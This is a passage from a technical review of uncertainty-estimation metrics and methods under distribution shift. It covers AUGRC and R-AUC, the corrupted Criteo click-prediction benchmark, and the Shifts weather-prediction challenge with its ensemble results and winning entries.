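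They propose to divide by $N$, which gives the *generalised risk*, the probability that a prediction is both accepted and wrong. The area under its curve, AUGRC, has a closed form for right-or-wrong errors:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2,$$

where acc is accuracy and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the error-detection ROC-AUC. Draw two predictions at random. AUGRC is half the chance that both are wrong, or that exactly one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. It gets better whenever accuracy or ranking does while the other stays fixed. At 80% accuracy it is 0.10 for a random ranking and 0.02 for a perfect one. Both classifiers with constant confidence, the calibrated and the overconfident one, would score 0.10.

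Traub and colleagues note that error-retention curves, which the Shifts tasks use, correspond to their generalised-risk curves. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, R-AUC and AUGRC are the same quantity, so the objection to AURC does not apply to R-AUC. In this case, substituting the formula into the ratio that compares R-AUC with the random and optimal curves gives exactly $2\,\text{AUROC}_f - 1$, which does not depend on accuracy. Subtracting the optimal area from AURC, a common correction, gives a result that still depends on accuracy.

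The objection does apply to the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of risk and rejection rate in place of coverage. Hofman and colleagues used this measure to find that a single model is competitive at identifying its own likely errors on ImageNet. The finding may well hold under AUGRC, but one would have to check.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both AURC and AUGRC, and the three best methods differed between the two metrics on five of the datasets. Both rankings were stable when they resampled the test data 500 times, so chance does not explain the difference. They still accept selective risk at a single fixed threshold, where it is the right figure to give a patient whose prediction the system has accepted.

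AUGRC is useful for comparing whole systems whose accuracy differs, but it is not an independent check when comparing two confidence measures computed from the same predictor's output. Accuracy is then identical for both, so by the formula above AUGRC must order them exactly as the error-detection ROC-AUC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare diseases, makes this kind of comparison and confirmed the formula on its own runs to within $10^{-5}$.

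### Single operating points and the cost of labels

Any area averages over rejection rates that nobody may intend to use. In one test from *One Score, Two Decisions*, on matching medical terms to database entries, one measure did better over the whole curve but the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, though that gap was too uncertain to be conclusive. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains that such conflicts can arise when a method leads while the model answers 50 to 70% of inputs, which can give it the best area even if it is inferior at 80%. This happened in the paper's experiment with Monte Carlo dropout.

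A user who knows the tolerable error can set it as a target risk and measure what share of inputs the model can answer without exceeding it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for identifying molecules from mass spectra. The threshold for answering comes from data on which the risk was controlled, so under distribution shift the user has to check that the error on the new data stays below the target, as the paper does on its held-out evaluation data.

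Small conventions also affect the areas. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, points out that replacing the trapezoid rule with a sum over right endpoints adds the mean error divided by $2n$. In the four-prediction example, this raises the area for the perfect ranking from 0.81 to 1.25. Because the extra term depends on accuracy, it can reverse a close comparison on a small test set, but it is negligible on a million records. Kuboyama and *ShiftGuard* both handle ties by averaging over all orders of the tied predictions, so the result does not depend on how the file is sorted.

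Ranking scores also need more labelled data than accuracy does, which is awkward when the shifted data are new and labels are expensive. When two classifiers make the same prediction for a record, its label cannot affect which is more accurate, but it can affect which has the better AUGRC, because the two may rank that record differently by confidence. In Kuboyama's 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling only the records on which the classifiers disagreed was always enough to identify the more accurate one, but never enough to identify the one with the better AUGRC. Even when the most informative labels were chosen in hindsight, determining the AUGRC winner took 56 to 57% of the labels on average.

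## Predicting advertisement clicks with corrupted inputs

An advertiser bidding for space on a web page needs to know how likely a click is. If a click is worth €1 to the advertiser and a model predicts a 4% chance when the true chance is 2%, the advertiser bids twice what the space is worth. This can happen even if the model ranks all the advertisements correctly, so calibration matters as well as ranking.

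*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) includes click prediction as one of the tasks in a large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. The study corrupts the test data in increasing steps to track how each method performs as the inputs go from clean to nearly useless.

### The data and the corruption

The advertising company Criteo released the data for a public contest, the Display Advertising Challenge. The dataset has 37 million records, each with 13 numerical features, 26 categorical features and a label for whether the user clicked. About 25% of the labels are clicks. Because of this imbalance, Ovadia and colleagues report AUC instead of accuracy.

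A categorical feature takes one of many unordered values, or tokens, such as an advertiser's identity code. New tokens keep appearing, so the model can't keep a separate entry for each. A fixed formula (a hash) instead assigns each token to one of between 12 and 9,781 buckets, depending on the feature. For the larger features, the network learns a short vector for each bucket. When two tokens land in the same bucket (a hash collision), the network can't distinguish them. The encoded tokens and the 13 numerical features then pass through three hidden layers. On clean data, the network reached a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of about 0.5, compared with 0.44 for the contest's winners.

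The corruption replaces each categorical feature of a test record with a random new token at a fixed probability, which sets the severity. It leaves the numerical features and the labels unchanged. A probability of 10% changes an average of 2.6 of the 26 categorical features and leaves about 6% of records intact. At 75%, an average of 19.5 categorical features are replaced.

Ovadia and colleagues compared the plain network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight and averages the predictions over random draws of the weights. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that reduce computation by treating only the last layer as random. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, but all methods used the layer sizes that worked best for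 the plain network.

### Scores as corruption grows

The paper plots the scores at every corruption level and tabulates their quartiles across the levels. Brier scores get worse as corruption increases, so the lower quartile roughly represents mild corruption and the upper quartile heavy corruption. Each cell below gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile, and lower values are better throughout.

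| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.353 / 0.385 / 0.409 | 0.581 / 0.788 / 0.986 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.355 / 0.391 / 0.416 | 0.594 / 0.829 / 1.047 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.350 / 0.373 / 0.393 | 0.532 / 0.577 / 0.624 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.353 / 0.379 / 0.403 | 0.542 / 0.600 / 0.664 | 0.052 / 0.100 / 0.136 |
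| Variational, last layer | 0.361 / 0.396 / 0.421 | 0.554 / 0.633 / 0.711 | 0.066 / 0.127 / 0.162 |
| Variational, all layers | 0.512 / 0.512 / 0.512 | 7.479 / 7.479 / 7.479 | 0.254 / 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.336 / 0.366 / 0.395 | 0.508 / 0.552 / 0.608 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

A useful baseline for these numbers is a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts a 25% chance of a click. Corruption doesn't change the labels, so this model would get a Brier score of about 0.375 and an NLL of about 0.56 at every level. (The Brier scores in the table match the version that sums over both classes.) The plain network's median Brier score is worse than the baseline's. Its NLL is worse even at the lower quartile, so it did worse than the baseline by NLL on about three quarters of the corruption levels. The ensemble still beats the baseline at the median on both scores, but no method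 does at the upper quartile.

Full variational inference failed. Its scores don't change with corruption, and they are about what a network would get by predicting almost no chance of a click for every record. Ovadia and colleagues say the method was hard to train.

The ensemble had the best AUC and Brier score over most of the range, but dropout had a better Brier score above 60% corruption. A median hides this kind of reversal. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) warns of the same problem with calibration methods, which can help in one test condition and hurt in another while the pooled average looks fine.

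By ECE, however, the ensemble was no better than the plain network, with medians of 0.100 and 0.097. A decomposition of the Brier score helps to explain this:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty here depends only on the overall click rate. Resolution measures how far the click rates of records with different predictions differ from that overall rate. Reliability is the average squared gap between predicted and observed rates, so lower is better. Most of the damage from corruption was to reliability. The ensemble had better reliability than the other methods over most of the range, but it lost resolution fastest. ECE averages the same kind of gap without squaring it, so the ensemble probably had many moderate gaps and few very large ones. Its NLL was 0.552 at the median, against 0.788 for the plain network, which is consistent with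 this explanation because NLL penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

### Why temperature scaling made the probabilities worse

Temperature scaling did worse than the plain network on all three scores, at all three quartiles. AUC could not have shown this difference, because temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number, which leaves the order of the click predictions, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

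The fitted temperature was almost certainly below 1. The network had made only one pass through the training data and may have been slightly underconfident on clean validation records. A temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence by moving probabilities away from 50%. The network was already overconfident on corrupted records, so moving its probabilities further from 50% increased the error.

*Health-Margin-Aware Load Redistribution from Calibrated Sensor Evidence* reports that the temperatures chosen on clean industrial sensor records averaged 0.82. With 10% synthetic noise in the inputs, macro-F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.672 and ECE rose to 0.229. Conformal prediction failed on the same data, with coverage falling to about 70%.

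A better temperature would have helped somewhat, but no single temperature can fully correct this kind of error. Suppose that 18% of the corrupted records with a predicted click probability of 10% end in a click, and 32% of those with a predicted probability of 40%. Both rates are closer than the predictions to the overall rate of 25%, as expected when the inputs carry less information. Moving the 10% prediction to 18% takes a temperature of about 1.45. Moving the 40% prediction to 32% takes a temperature of about 0.54, and a temperature of 1.45 would raise it to 43% instead. If the inputs become worthless, the right prediction is 25% for every record, but a very high temperature moves every prediction close to 50%.

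Temperature scaling can fail when classes are imbalanced, even without a shift. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Some were tree ensembles that give the rarer class extra weight in training. Their probabilities bunched at the two ends of the range, and temperature scaling failed to correct them. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible because it fits a rising step function instead of a single number, worked best for four of the five models. But it also learns its correction from held-out data, so the correction may not fit after a shift.

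One option is to fit the correction on data that have already shifted a little. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* did this for a pretrained robot-control model, calibrating on moderately randomised scenes and testing on stronger and combined shifts. Overall ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.10, but in the unshifted setting it rose from 0.009 to 0.049. The method also requires guessing in advance roughly what kind of shift will occur.

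### Why the ensemble lost less

Training data constrain a network only where they vary. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a logistic regression in which one input hardly changes during training. Almost any coefficient for that input fits the data, because the constant term can absorb its effect. The choice of coefficient matters when a test record has a new value for that input. A single network learns one coefficient, and its output does not show that others would have fitted equally well. Ten networks with different random starts can learn different ones. Something similar probably happens with scrambled tokens, which create combinations that rarely or never appeared in training.

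Disagreement then improves the average prediction, and for the Brier score the gain is exact. In the two-class version,

$$\text{mean Brier of the members} = \text{Brier of the ensemble} + 2 \times \text{variance of the members' probabilities}.$$

If three members give click chances of 5%, 10% and 45%, the ensemble predicts their average, 20%. If the user then clicks, the member that gave 5% has an NLL of 3.0, while the ensemble's is 1.6. If the plain network is typical of the ten members, its median NLL deficit of 0.019 implies that their probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which is large relative to the average chance of 25%.

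Ovadia and colleagues write that the ensemble's lead generally grows with the shift. In the table, its lead over the plain network in NLL grows from 0.07 to 0.24 to 0.38, but its lead in Brier score is closer to flat, at 0.017, 0.019 and 0.014.

Ovadia and colleagues tested on images whether ten networks do better than one simply because they have more capacity. They doubled the number of filters in a single network, and the wider network was no better under medium or heavy shift. They also found that five members gave most of the benefit, which matters to a service that has to run every member on every request.

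### The same methods on images and text

For photographs, the comparison used the corruptions of ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built in 2019 by applying digital corruptions such as blur or noise to the ImageNet validation images at five intensities. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of corruption, which makes 80 corrupted versions, and did the same to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the median Brier score and median ECE.

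| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.425 / 0.127 | 0.733 / 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 / 0.049 | 0.726 / 0.072 |
| Dropout | 0.349 / 0.034 | 0.754 / 0.043 |
| Variational, all layers | 0.363 / 0.064 | not feasible |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 / 0.037 | 0.667 / 0.032 |

The ensemble has the best Brier score on both image sets, as it does on the clicks, and on the images its ECE is also far better than the plain network's. Temperature scaling helps on the images, although it was harmful on the clicks. Image networks of that period were overconfident even on clean photographs, so their fitted temperature would have been above 1. This moved the probabilities in the right direction under shift, but not far enough. On the CIFAR-10 versions at the upper quartile, ECE was 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble.

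Dropout's ranking is less clear. The paper's text describes it as consistently better than temperature scaling on images, but on ImageNet its Brier score is worse than those of both temperature scaling and the plain network. Variational inference's results varied the most. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the team rotated and displaced, it had the lowest accuracy on clean data but by far the best Brier score under heavy shift. It did reasonably well on CIFAR-10, but the team could not get it to work on ImageNet. A method's success on small images was therefore a poor guide to using it on click logs.

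In the text test, Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts from ten other topics, where none of its possible answers was right. Calibration can't be scored in the usual way on such posts, so they checked whether the network became less certain. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics, and temperature scaling hardly raised entropy. *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, a more recent comparison of uncertainty methods for text classification in several languages, also found that scores taken directly from a single model's class probabilities became less reliable when the domain changed, while Monte Carlo dropout still performed well.

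### Do random tokens resemble a changing advertising market?

Ovadia and colleagues claim only that their scheme "coarsely simulates" tokens that appear and disappear over time, for example through hash collisions. For that purpose, it has the usual advantages of artificial corruption: the severity is known and nothing else changes.

When a new advertiser enters the market, the advertiser, campaign and product tokens may all be new at once, while the user's device and country are familiar. Replacing tokens independently instead spreads the corruption across all 26 features and can create combinations that would never occur. It also replaces common and rare tokens at the same rate, although turnover in a real market is probably greatest among the rare ones. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) adds graded noise to the numerical columns of tables. To test the effect of dependence between columns,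 it compares independent noise with noise that follows the correlations in the data, at the same strength per column. The paper also notes that a sufficiently general family of noise is hard to design and depends on the domain.

Ovadia and colleagues class their corruptions as covariate shift, but by the strict definition they cause conditional shift, because a corrupted record keeps the label that belonged to its original tokens. Some of the records that now seem to come from a popular advertiser came from another one, so the advertiser's token predicts clicks less well than it did in training. The corruptions also produce unusual inputs, on which the members of an ensemble can disagree. But if users tire of an advertisement, the inputs look the same as before, so nothing new causes the members to disagree.

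Two other common changes are missing. The share of clicks stays at 25% throughout, whereas it varied from day to day in the log that Liu used. A medical simulation study, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), gives some idea of how such a change can affect predictions. In an exploratory test on real data, it found that none of its models was protected against a change in the event rate, and that recalibration on local records removed most of the error. Features may also disappear from the log or be added to it. *TabFSBench* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, feature shift, and provides a benchmark for it.

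The last difficulty is that much of the severity scale may be harsher than the shift a deployed system faces. At the median level, the plain network was already worse than a constant prediction. Liu found AUC only slightly lower on the nearest future day than in a random split, so an advertising system that retrains often should sit near the mild end of the Criteo scale. The ensemble's lead in Brier score was already 0.017 at the lower quartile, so it is much more relevant in practice than dropout's advantage above 60% corruption.

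### Later results, including pretrained models

Calibration also worsens in other experiments that add graded noise to tabular data. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers* (2026) classified stars, galaxies and quasars using their redshift and their brightness in several colours. When noise reduced the signal-to-noise ratio to 5, every model became overconfident, including XGBoost, which was the best calibrated on clean data. *Quantifying the impact of Gaussian noise on aleatoric uncertainty in healthcare data* added noise to tables on heart disease and diabetes and found deep ensembles more robust than the alternatives, in line with the Criteo result.

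*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* reports a more encouraging result. As the standard deviation of the noise on the input features grew from 0.5 to 2.0, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 59.3% and the network's average entropy rose steadily, so the network became less certain as it became less accurate. Entropy alone can't show whether it became uncertain enough, so calibration scores are needed to assess that.

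The older *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) also gives evidence that elaborate methods may not be worth using on tabular data. It compared uncertainty methods on seven tabular datasets, for tasks such as finding errors and detecting shift, and found that simple baselines were often sufficient.

Large pretrained image models respond to shift differently from older models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested older and newer models on ImageNet-C and on naturally shifted photographs. The older ones behaved as in 2019, going from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the shift grew. The newer ones were usually underconfident on in-domain images and moved towards good calibration, or slight overconfidence, under shift. Temperature scaling did harm under the same conditions on the click data. For an underconfident model, the temperature fitted on in-domain images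 is below 1, which would make the model too confident on shifted ones.

Low average confidence doesn't rule out confident mistakes either. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) report that CLIP-type models, which classify an image by comparing it with written labels, often assign high confidence to a wrong label. Their score, which measures how typical an image is of its predicted class, detected errors better than temperature scaling did on all five of their datasets.

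ImageNet-C remains in use, but ECE alone can miss a model's failure. *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026) cut ECE on ImageNet-C from 0.105 to 0.056 by adding a particular kind of random noise inside the network. At the strongest noise setting the network collapsed, and the paper counts that setting as a failure even though ECE could still be small.

Language models can learn to state their confidence, and some of that skill carries over to new material. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and found that their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions. It treats a third set, SimpleQA, separately as a more extreme shift, and describes calibration away from the training data as still difficult.

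The closest modern counterpart to the Criteo network is a tabular foundation model, which learns from huge numbers of tables, often synthetic, and then predicts on a new table without further training. Changing that initial training might make the model more robust. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a version of TabPFN, one such model, trained on synthetic tables that change over time. Its accuracy on shifted data was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the standard version's on two datasets and 5 to 8 points lower on three. The paper argues that any fixed assumption that helps with one family of shifts must hurt performance on another.

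Ensembling such models also helps less than ensembling ordinary networks. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) combined six of them and gained less than one percentage point of accuracy for 253 times the computation. The six had learned from similar synthetic tables and made largely the same mistakes, so averaging could correct few of them. A combiner trained to increase accuracy did so by making the probabilities more extreme, which damaged calibration. The paper leaves open whether adding boosted trees, a different kind of model, would make the mistakes varied enough for averaging to help.

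## Weather prediction from ten million rows of station data

The Criteo test scrambles advertising tokens, so the severity of the shift is known, but the resulting data may not resemble any real market. The Shifts project instead used data that had shifted naturally. Yandex started the project in 2021 with researchers from the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, and built a competition around the data for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants from 13 countries took part in the development phase, and 17 teams and individuals went on to the evaluation phase.

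According to the home page of Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, entrants could start building models on the training and development data on 20 July 2021. They received the evaluation inputs, without the true values or the metadata, on 17 October and had until 7 November to submit predictions. The best entry in each of the three tracks, one for each Shifts task, could win $5,000.

Malinin and colleagues chose weather prediction as a stand-in for tasks that use medical and financial tables, which are hard to obtain in large numbers. Although the project is about safety, weather prediction is not a high-risk application, as acknowledged in Yandex Research's launch post, *Shifts Challenge at NeurIPS 2021*. Weather records also drift over time and contain few examples of some groups. Stations are common where people live but rare in the polar regions and the Sahara, much as some kinds of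 patient are rare in hospital records.

### What the model receives and predicts

Each row describes one place at one time. The ten million rows come from about 8,000 weather stations that reported roughly every three hours from September 2018 to September 2019. One task is to predict the air temperature two metres above the ground. A separate task is to predict which of nine combinations of cloud and precipitation the station recorded, such as "rain, partly cloudy" or "no precipitation, no clouds".

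Most of the 123 input features come from three numerical weather models, which simulate the atmosphere with physical equations: the Global Forecast System, the Canadian Meteorological Center's model, and the Weather Research and Forecasting model, which Yandex ran on its own servers. The features include each model's forecast of the temperature two metres above the ground, so a learner can start from these forecasts and learn when they are wrong and by how much.

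This also suggests how distribution shift can harm forecasts. If a physical model runs too warm over temperate land in winter but too cold over northern forest in June, a correction learned from the winter records makes the June forecast worse. Each row's time, latitude, longitude and climate type are metadata rather than part of the 123 features, though the sun's elevation and the location's usual temperature partly indicate season and place.

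### The partition

Malinin and colleagues assigned every row to one of five climate types using the Köppen classification, a standard map of the world's climates. They then divided the rows by climate and date.

| Part | Climates | Dates | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tropical, dry, mild temperate | September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | 3,129,592 |
| Development, in-domain | Same as training | Same as training | 50,000 |
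| Development, shifted | Snow | 8 July to 1 September 2019 | 50,000 |
| Evaluation, in-domain | Same as training | Same as training | 561,105 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Snow, polar | 14 May to 8 July 2019 | 576,626 |

The canonical partition contains about 4.4 million rows, less than half of the full dataset. It leaves out rows such as those from snow climates in winter or tropical climates in summer. Only 9% of the shifted evaluation rows come from polar climates, so most are from early summer in places with snowy winters.

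Some of the nine precipitation classes were so rare that the training data had no examples of them. Malinin and colleagues added two dummy rows so that every class would appear at least once. The features in these rows are averages over the whole training set, so a model can learn little about a class from one of them.

The in-domain evaluation rows come from the same seven months as the training rows, so the training set usually contains other records from the same days. As with the random splits of ship and rainfall data, this probably makes the in-domain scores somewhat too good.

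### Errors on in-domain and shifted data

The baseline uses CatBoost, a library for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Each temperature model has 20,000 trees and outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble combines ten such models with different random seeds. The table gives the results on the evaluation data.

| | In-domain | Shifted | All |
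|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature RMSE, single model (°C) | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.16 |
| Temperature RMSE, ensemble (°C) | 1.52 | 2.37 | 2.00 |
| Precipitation accuracy, single model | 66.7% | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| Precipitation accuracy, ensemble | 68.2% | 46.7% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the commonest class | 37.9% | 30.0% | 33.9% |

The ensemble's RMSE rises by 0.85°C on the shifted data. Its precipitation accuracy falls by 21.5 percentage points, and its margin over always guessing the most common class falls from 30.3 points to 16.7. Its macro-averaged F1 falls from 44.1% to 22.2%.

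Ensembling ten models takes ten times the computation and lowers the RMSE over the whole evaluation set by only 7%, from 2.16 to 2.00°C. But it lowers R-AUC, the area under the error-retention curve, by 42%, from 2.320 to 1.335.

### Why R-AUC fell so much further than RMSE

Part of the difference arises because R-AUC here uses squared errors, and the mean squared error fell by 14%, twice as much as the root mean squared error. The rest must come from how the predictions are ranked by uncertainty.

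Ranking predictions at random gives an R-AUC of half the mean squared error. For the single model this is $2.16^2/2 \approx 2.33$, and its R-AUC was 2.320, so its predicted variances were almost useless for finding its largest squared errors. The ensemble's R-AUC was 1.335, compared with 2.00 for a random ranking. About a third of the ensemble's improvement over the single model therefore comes from better predictions and two thirds from better ranking.

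Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, recomputed the baseline's scores on the development data with several uncertainty measures, which makes it possible to follow the improvement in steps. (The figure for a random order is half the ensemble's mean squared error.)

| Predictions | Ranked by | R-AUC |
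|---|---|---|
| Single model | Its own variance | 1.887 |
| Ensemble | Random order | 1.69 |
| Ensemble | Average of the members' variances | 1.419 |
| Ensemble | Average variance plus disagreement | 1.271 |

Averaging the ten models' variances helps a great deal on its own. One model may predict a very small variance for a row on which it is badly wrong, but ten models with different seeds seldom all do so on the same row. Adding the disagreement among the models helps further.

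Lakara and colleagues also checked the size of the variances. They sorted the predictions into bins by predicted variance and, for each bin, divided the gap between the RMSE and the predicted spread by the predicted spread. The average across bins was 3.55 for the single model and 1.08 for the ensemble, which was much better but still far from calibrated. A bin with an overstated spread can have a value of at most 1, so the single model's errors must have been several times larger than predicted in at least some bins.

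Ensembling does not always bring such a gain. Malinin and colleagues repeated the test with FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies the transformer architecture to the columns of a table. The last column below gives each R-AUC as a percentage of the value for a random ranking of the same predictions, so lower is better and 100% means the ranking is no better than random.

| Model | RMSE (°C) | R-AUC | Share of random |
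|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, single | 2.16 | 2.320 | 99% |
| CatBoost, ensemble | 2.00 | 1.335 | 67% |
| FT-Transformer, single | 2.05 | 1.386 | 66% |
| FT-Transformer, Monte Carlo dropout | 2.01 | 1.321 | 65% |
| FT-Transformer, ensemble | 1.92 | 1.168 | 63% |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.91 | 1.151 | 63% |

A single FT-Transformer ranks its errors about as well as an ensemble of ten CatBoost models. Ensembling FT-Transformers still lowers R-AUC by 16%, but mostly by making the predictions more accurate. The single CatBoost model is the exception in this table. Ensembling lowers its R-AUC from 2.320 to 1.335, which reflects the single model's poor variance estimates as much as the benefits of ensembling.

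The gain on the precipitation task was also smaller, with R-AUC falling from 0.180 to 0.164. When each prediction is either right or wrong, R-AUC and accuracy together determine the ROC-AUC for detecting errors, which works out to about 67% for a single model and 70% for the ensemble.

### One measure for errors and another for shift

An ensemble yields several uncertainty scores, and Malinin and colleagues compared three of them on the temperature task. **Total variance** measures total uncertainty and is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means.

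The variance of the means alone measures knowledge uncertainty. So does the **expected pairwise KL divergence** (EPKL), which compares the members' whole predicted distributions. The KL divergence is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and EPKL is its average over all pairs of members:

$$\text{EPKL} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

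If all members predict the same variance $\sigma^2$, EPKL simplifies to the variance of their means divided by $\sigma^2$, so it measures disagreement relative to the expected noise. Three models that predict 6, 10 and 14°C, each with a variance of 4, have an EPKL of about 2.7. With the same means and a variance of 16 each, the EPKL would be about 0.67.

For F1-AUC, an error of at most one degree counts as acceptable. ROC-AUC measures how well each score detects shift. The three scores performed as follows on the evaluation data.

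| Score | F1-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 52.4% | 66.0% |
| Variance of the means | 49.8% | 78.3% |
| EPKL | 50.4% | 79.9% |

Total variance is best for finding errors and worst for detecting shift. Two made-up rows show how this can happen. For a winter night in a mountain valley, a situation common in the training data, the members might predict a noise variance of 16, and their means might have a variance of 4. For a June afternoon in Siberia, they might predict a noise variance of 1, and their means might again have a variance of 4. The total variance is 20 for the valley and 5 for Siberia, so the valley forecast is likely to have the larger error. The EPKL is 0.25 for the valley and 4 for Siberia, so the Siberian row is less familiar. Both rankings are right, because noise can make a familiar situation harder to predict than an unfamiliar one.

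The precipitation task gave the same result. The ensemble's confidence was the best score for detecting errors, with an F1-AUC of 58.2% against 57.0% for mutual information, but its ROC-AUC for detecting shift was only 66.2%, against 83.4% for mutual information. A service should therefore use different scores for deciding which forecasts to withhold and for detecting when its model needs retraining.

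The finding about errors is less certain than the one about shift, because it depends on how errors are weighted. When Lakara and colleagues recalculated the results, total variance had the better F1-AUC, as in the original study, but EPKL had the better R-AUC, 1.227 against 1.271. A possible reason is that R-AUC, unlike F1-AUC, gives most of the weight to rare large errors, and ensemble members may disagree strongly on those rows. Malinin and colleagues also published 1.227 for the development data, although they name total variance as the score. Their figure of 1.335 for the evaluation data was probably also computed with EPKL.

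For FT-Transformer ensembles, the choice of uncertainty measure mattered much less. Total variance and EPKL had similar F1-AUC (53.8% and 53.6%) and ROC-AUC (65.0% and 67.7%). The networks made better predictions than the boosted trees but were much worse at detecting shifted rows.

*Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) introduced the method behind the CatBoost baseline. On other datasets, it found that knowledge uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs far better than total uncertainty, and that ensembles of boosted models offer little advantage in finding errors, since each model is already an ensemble of trees. The weather results do not fit the second finding, at least when measured by R-AUC.

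Shift that is easier to detect does not necessarily cause larger errors. EPKL detected shifted rows better in the development data (ROC-AUC 85.3%) than in the evaluation data (79.9%), but the ensemble's RMSE on those rows was lower in the development data (2.12°C against 2.37°C).

### The winning entries

Ivan Bondarenko won the weather track with an ensemble of 20 neural networks. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) reports an R-AUC of 1.141 on the evaluation data, 15% below the 1.335 of the organisers' baseline, which ranked 55th among 73 submissions. Stepan Andreev and Andrey Elnikov came second with 1.158, and a team from KDDI Research in Japan was third with 1.159.

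Each of Bondarenko's networks has 18 hidden layers and outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Very deep networks of this plain type are hard to train because the signal that adjusts the early layers fades on its way back from the output. He used self-normalizing units, whose outputs stay in a stable range from layer to layer. He also trained each network to predict coarse temperature classes at its twelfth layer, an easier task, so that the early layers would learn features useful for predicting the exact temperature. Before training, he sorted each input into bins and removed the linear correlations between the inputs.

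Some of these choices made little difference. Removing the binning gave an R-AUC of 1.142, and also simplifying the twelfth-layer task gave 1.153. The combined CatBoost and FT-Transformer ensembles of Malinin and colleagues scored 1.151, which would have ranked third among all submissions. Replacing boosted trees with an ensemble of networks accounts for most of the winning margin.

Bondarenko argues that decision trees are at a disadvantage under distribution shift because they cannot extrapolate. A tree predicts a constant value in each region of the inputs, so beyond the edge of the training data it keeps predicting the outermost region's value, whereas a network can continue a trend. His evidence is a toy example with one input, but the results for single models on the weather data fit the argument. CatBoost and FT-Transformer have almost the same in-domain RMSE, 1.60 and 1.62°C, but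 FT-Transformer's is lower on shifted data, 2.40 against 2.60°C. Bondarenko acknowledges that his broader claim, that deep learning will overtake older methods on tabular data as it did on images, needs evidence from more than one dataset.

### Later results on the same data

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) used the canonical partition to test whether special training methods make a network more robust. These methods divide the training data into domains and are meant to learn relations that hold in all of them. For example, Group DRO minimises the error on the worst domain, and CORAL penalises differences between domains in the network's features. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error, had a mean absolute error of 1.353°C on in-domain data and 1.741°C on shifted data. The nine special methods ranged from 1.734 to 1.770°C on the shifted data, so none was clearly better than ordinary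 training.

How Kolesnikov chose the settings mattered more than the training method. Ordinary training had a shifted error of 1.741°C when he picked the settings that did best on the shifted development data. Picking the settings that did best on in-domain development data instead lowered the in-domain error to 1.291°C but raised the shifted error to 1.803°C. A team without shifted data would have to choose its settings on in-domain data.

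Kolesnikov's networks also show that an in-domain score may be a poor measure of robustness. The CatBoost ensemble had a far better MAE than his plain network on in-domain data, at 1.11°C, but was no better on shifted data, at 1.75°C. The comparison slightly favors the network, since its settings were chosen on shifted data.

Kolesnikov measured only the errors, so his study cannot show whether the methods improve uncertainty estimates. Lakara and colleagues proposed a new uncertainty score, with an R-AUC of 0.584 on the development data, less than half the baseline's. But the score's formula seems to include the difference between the predicted and the true temperature. If so, nobody could compute the score before the true temperature was known, and its R-AUC is not comparable with the others.

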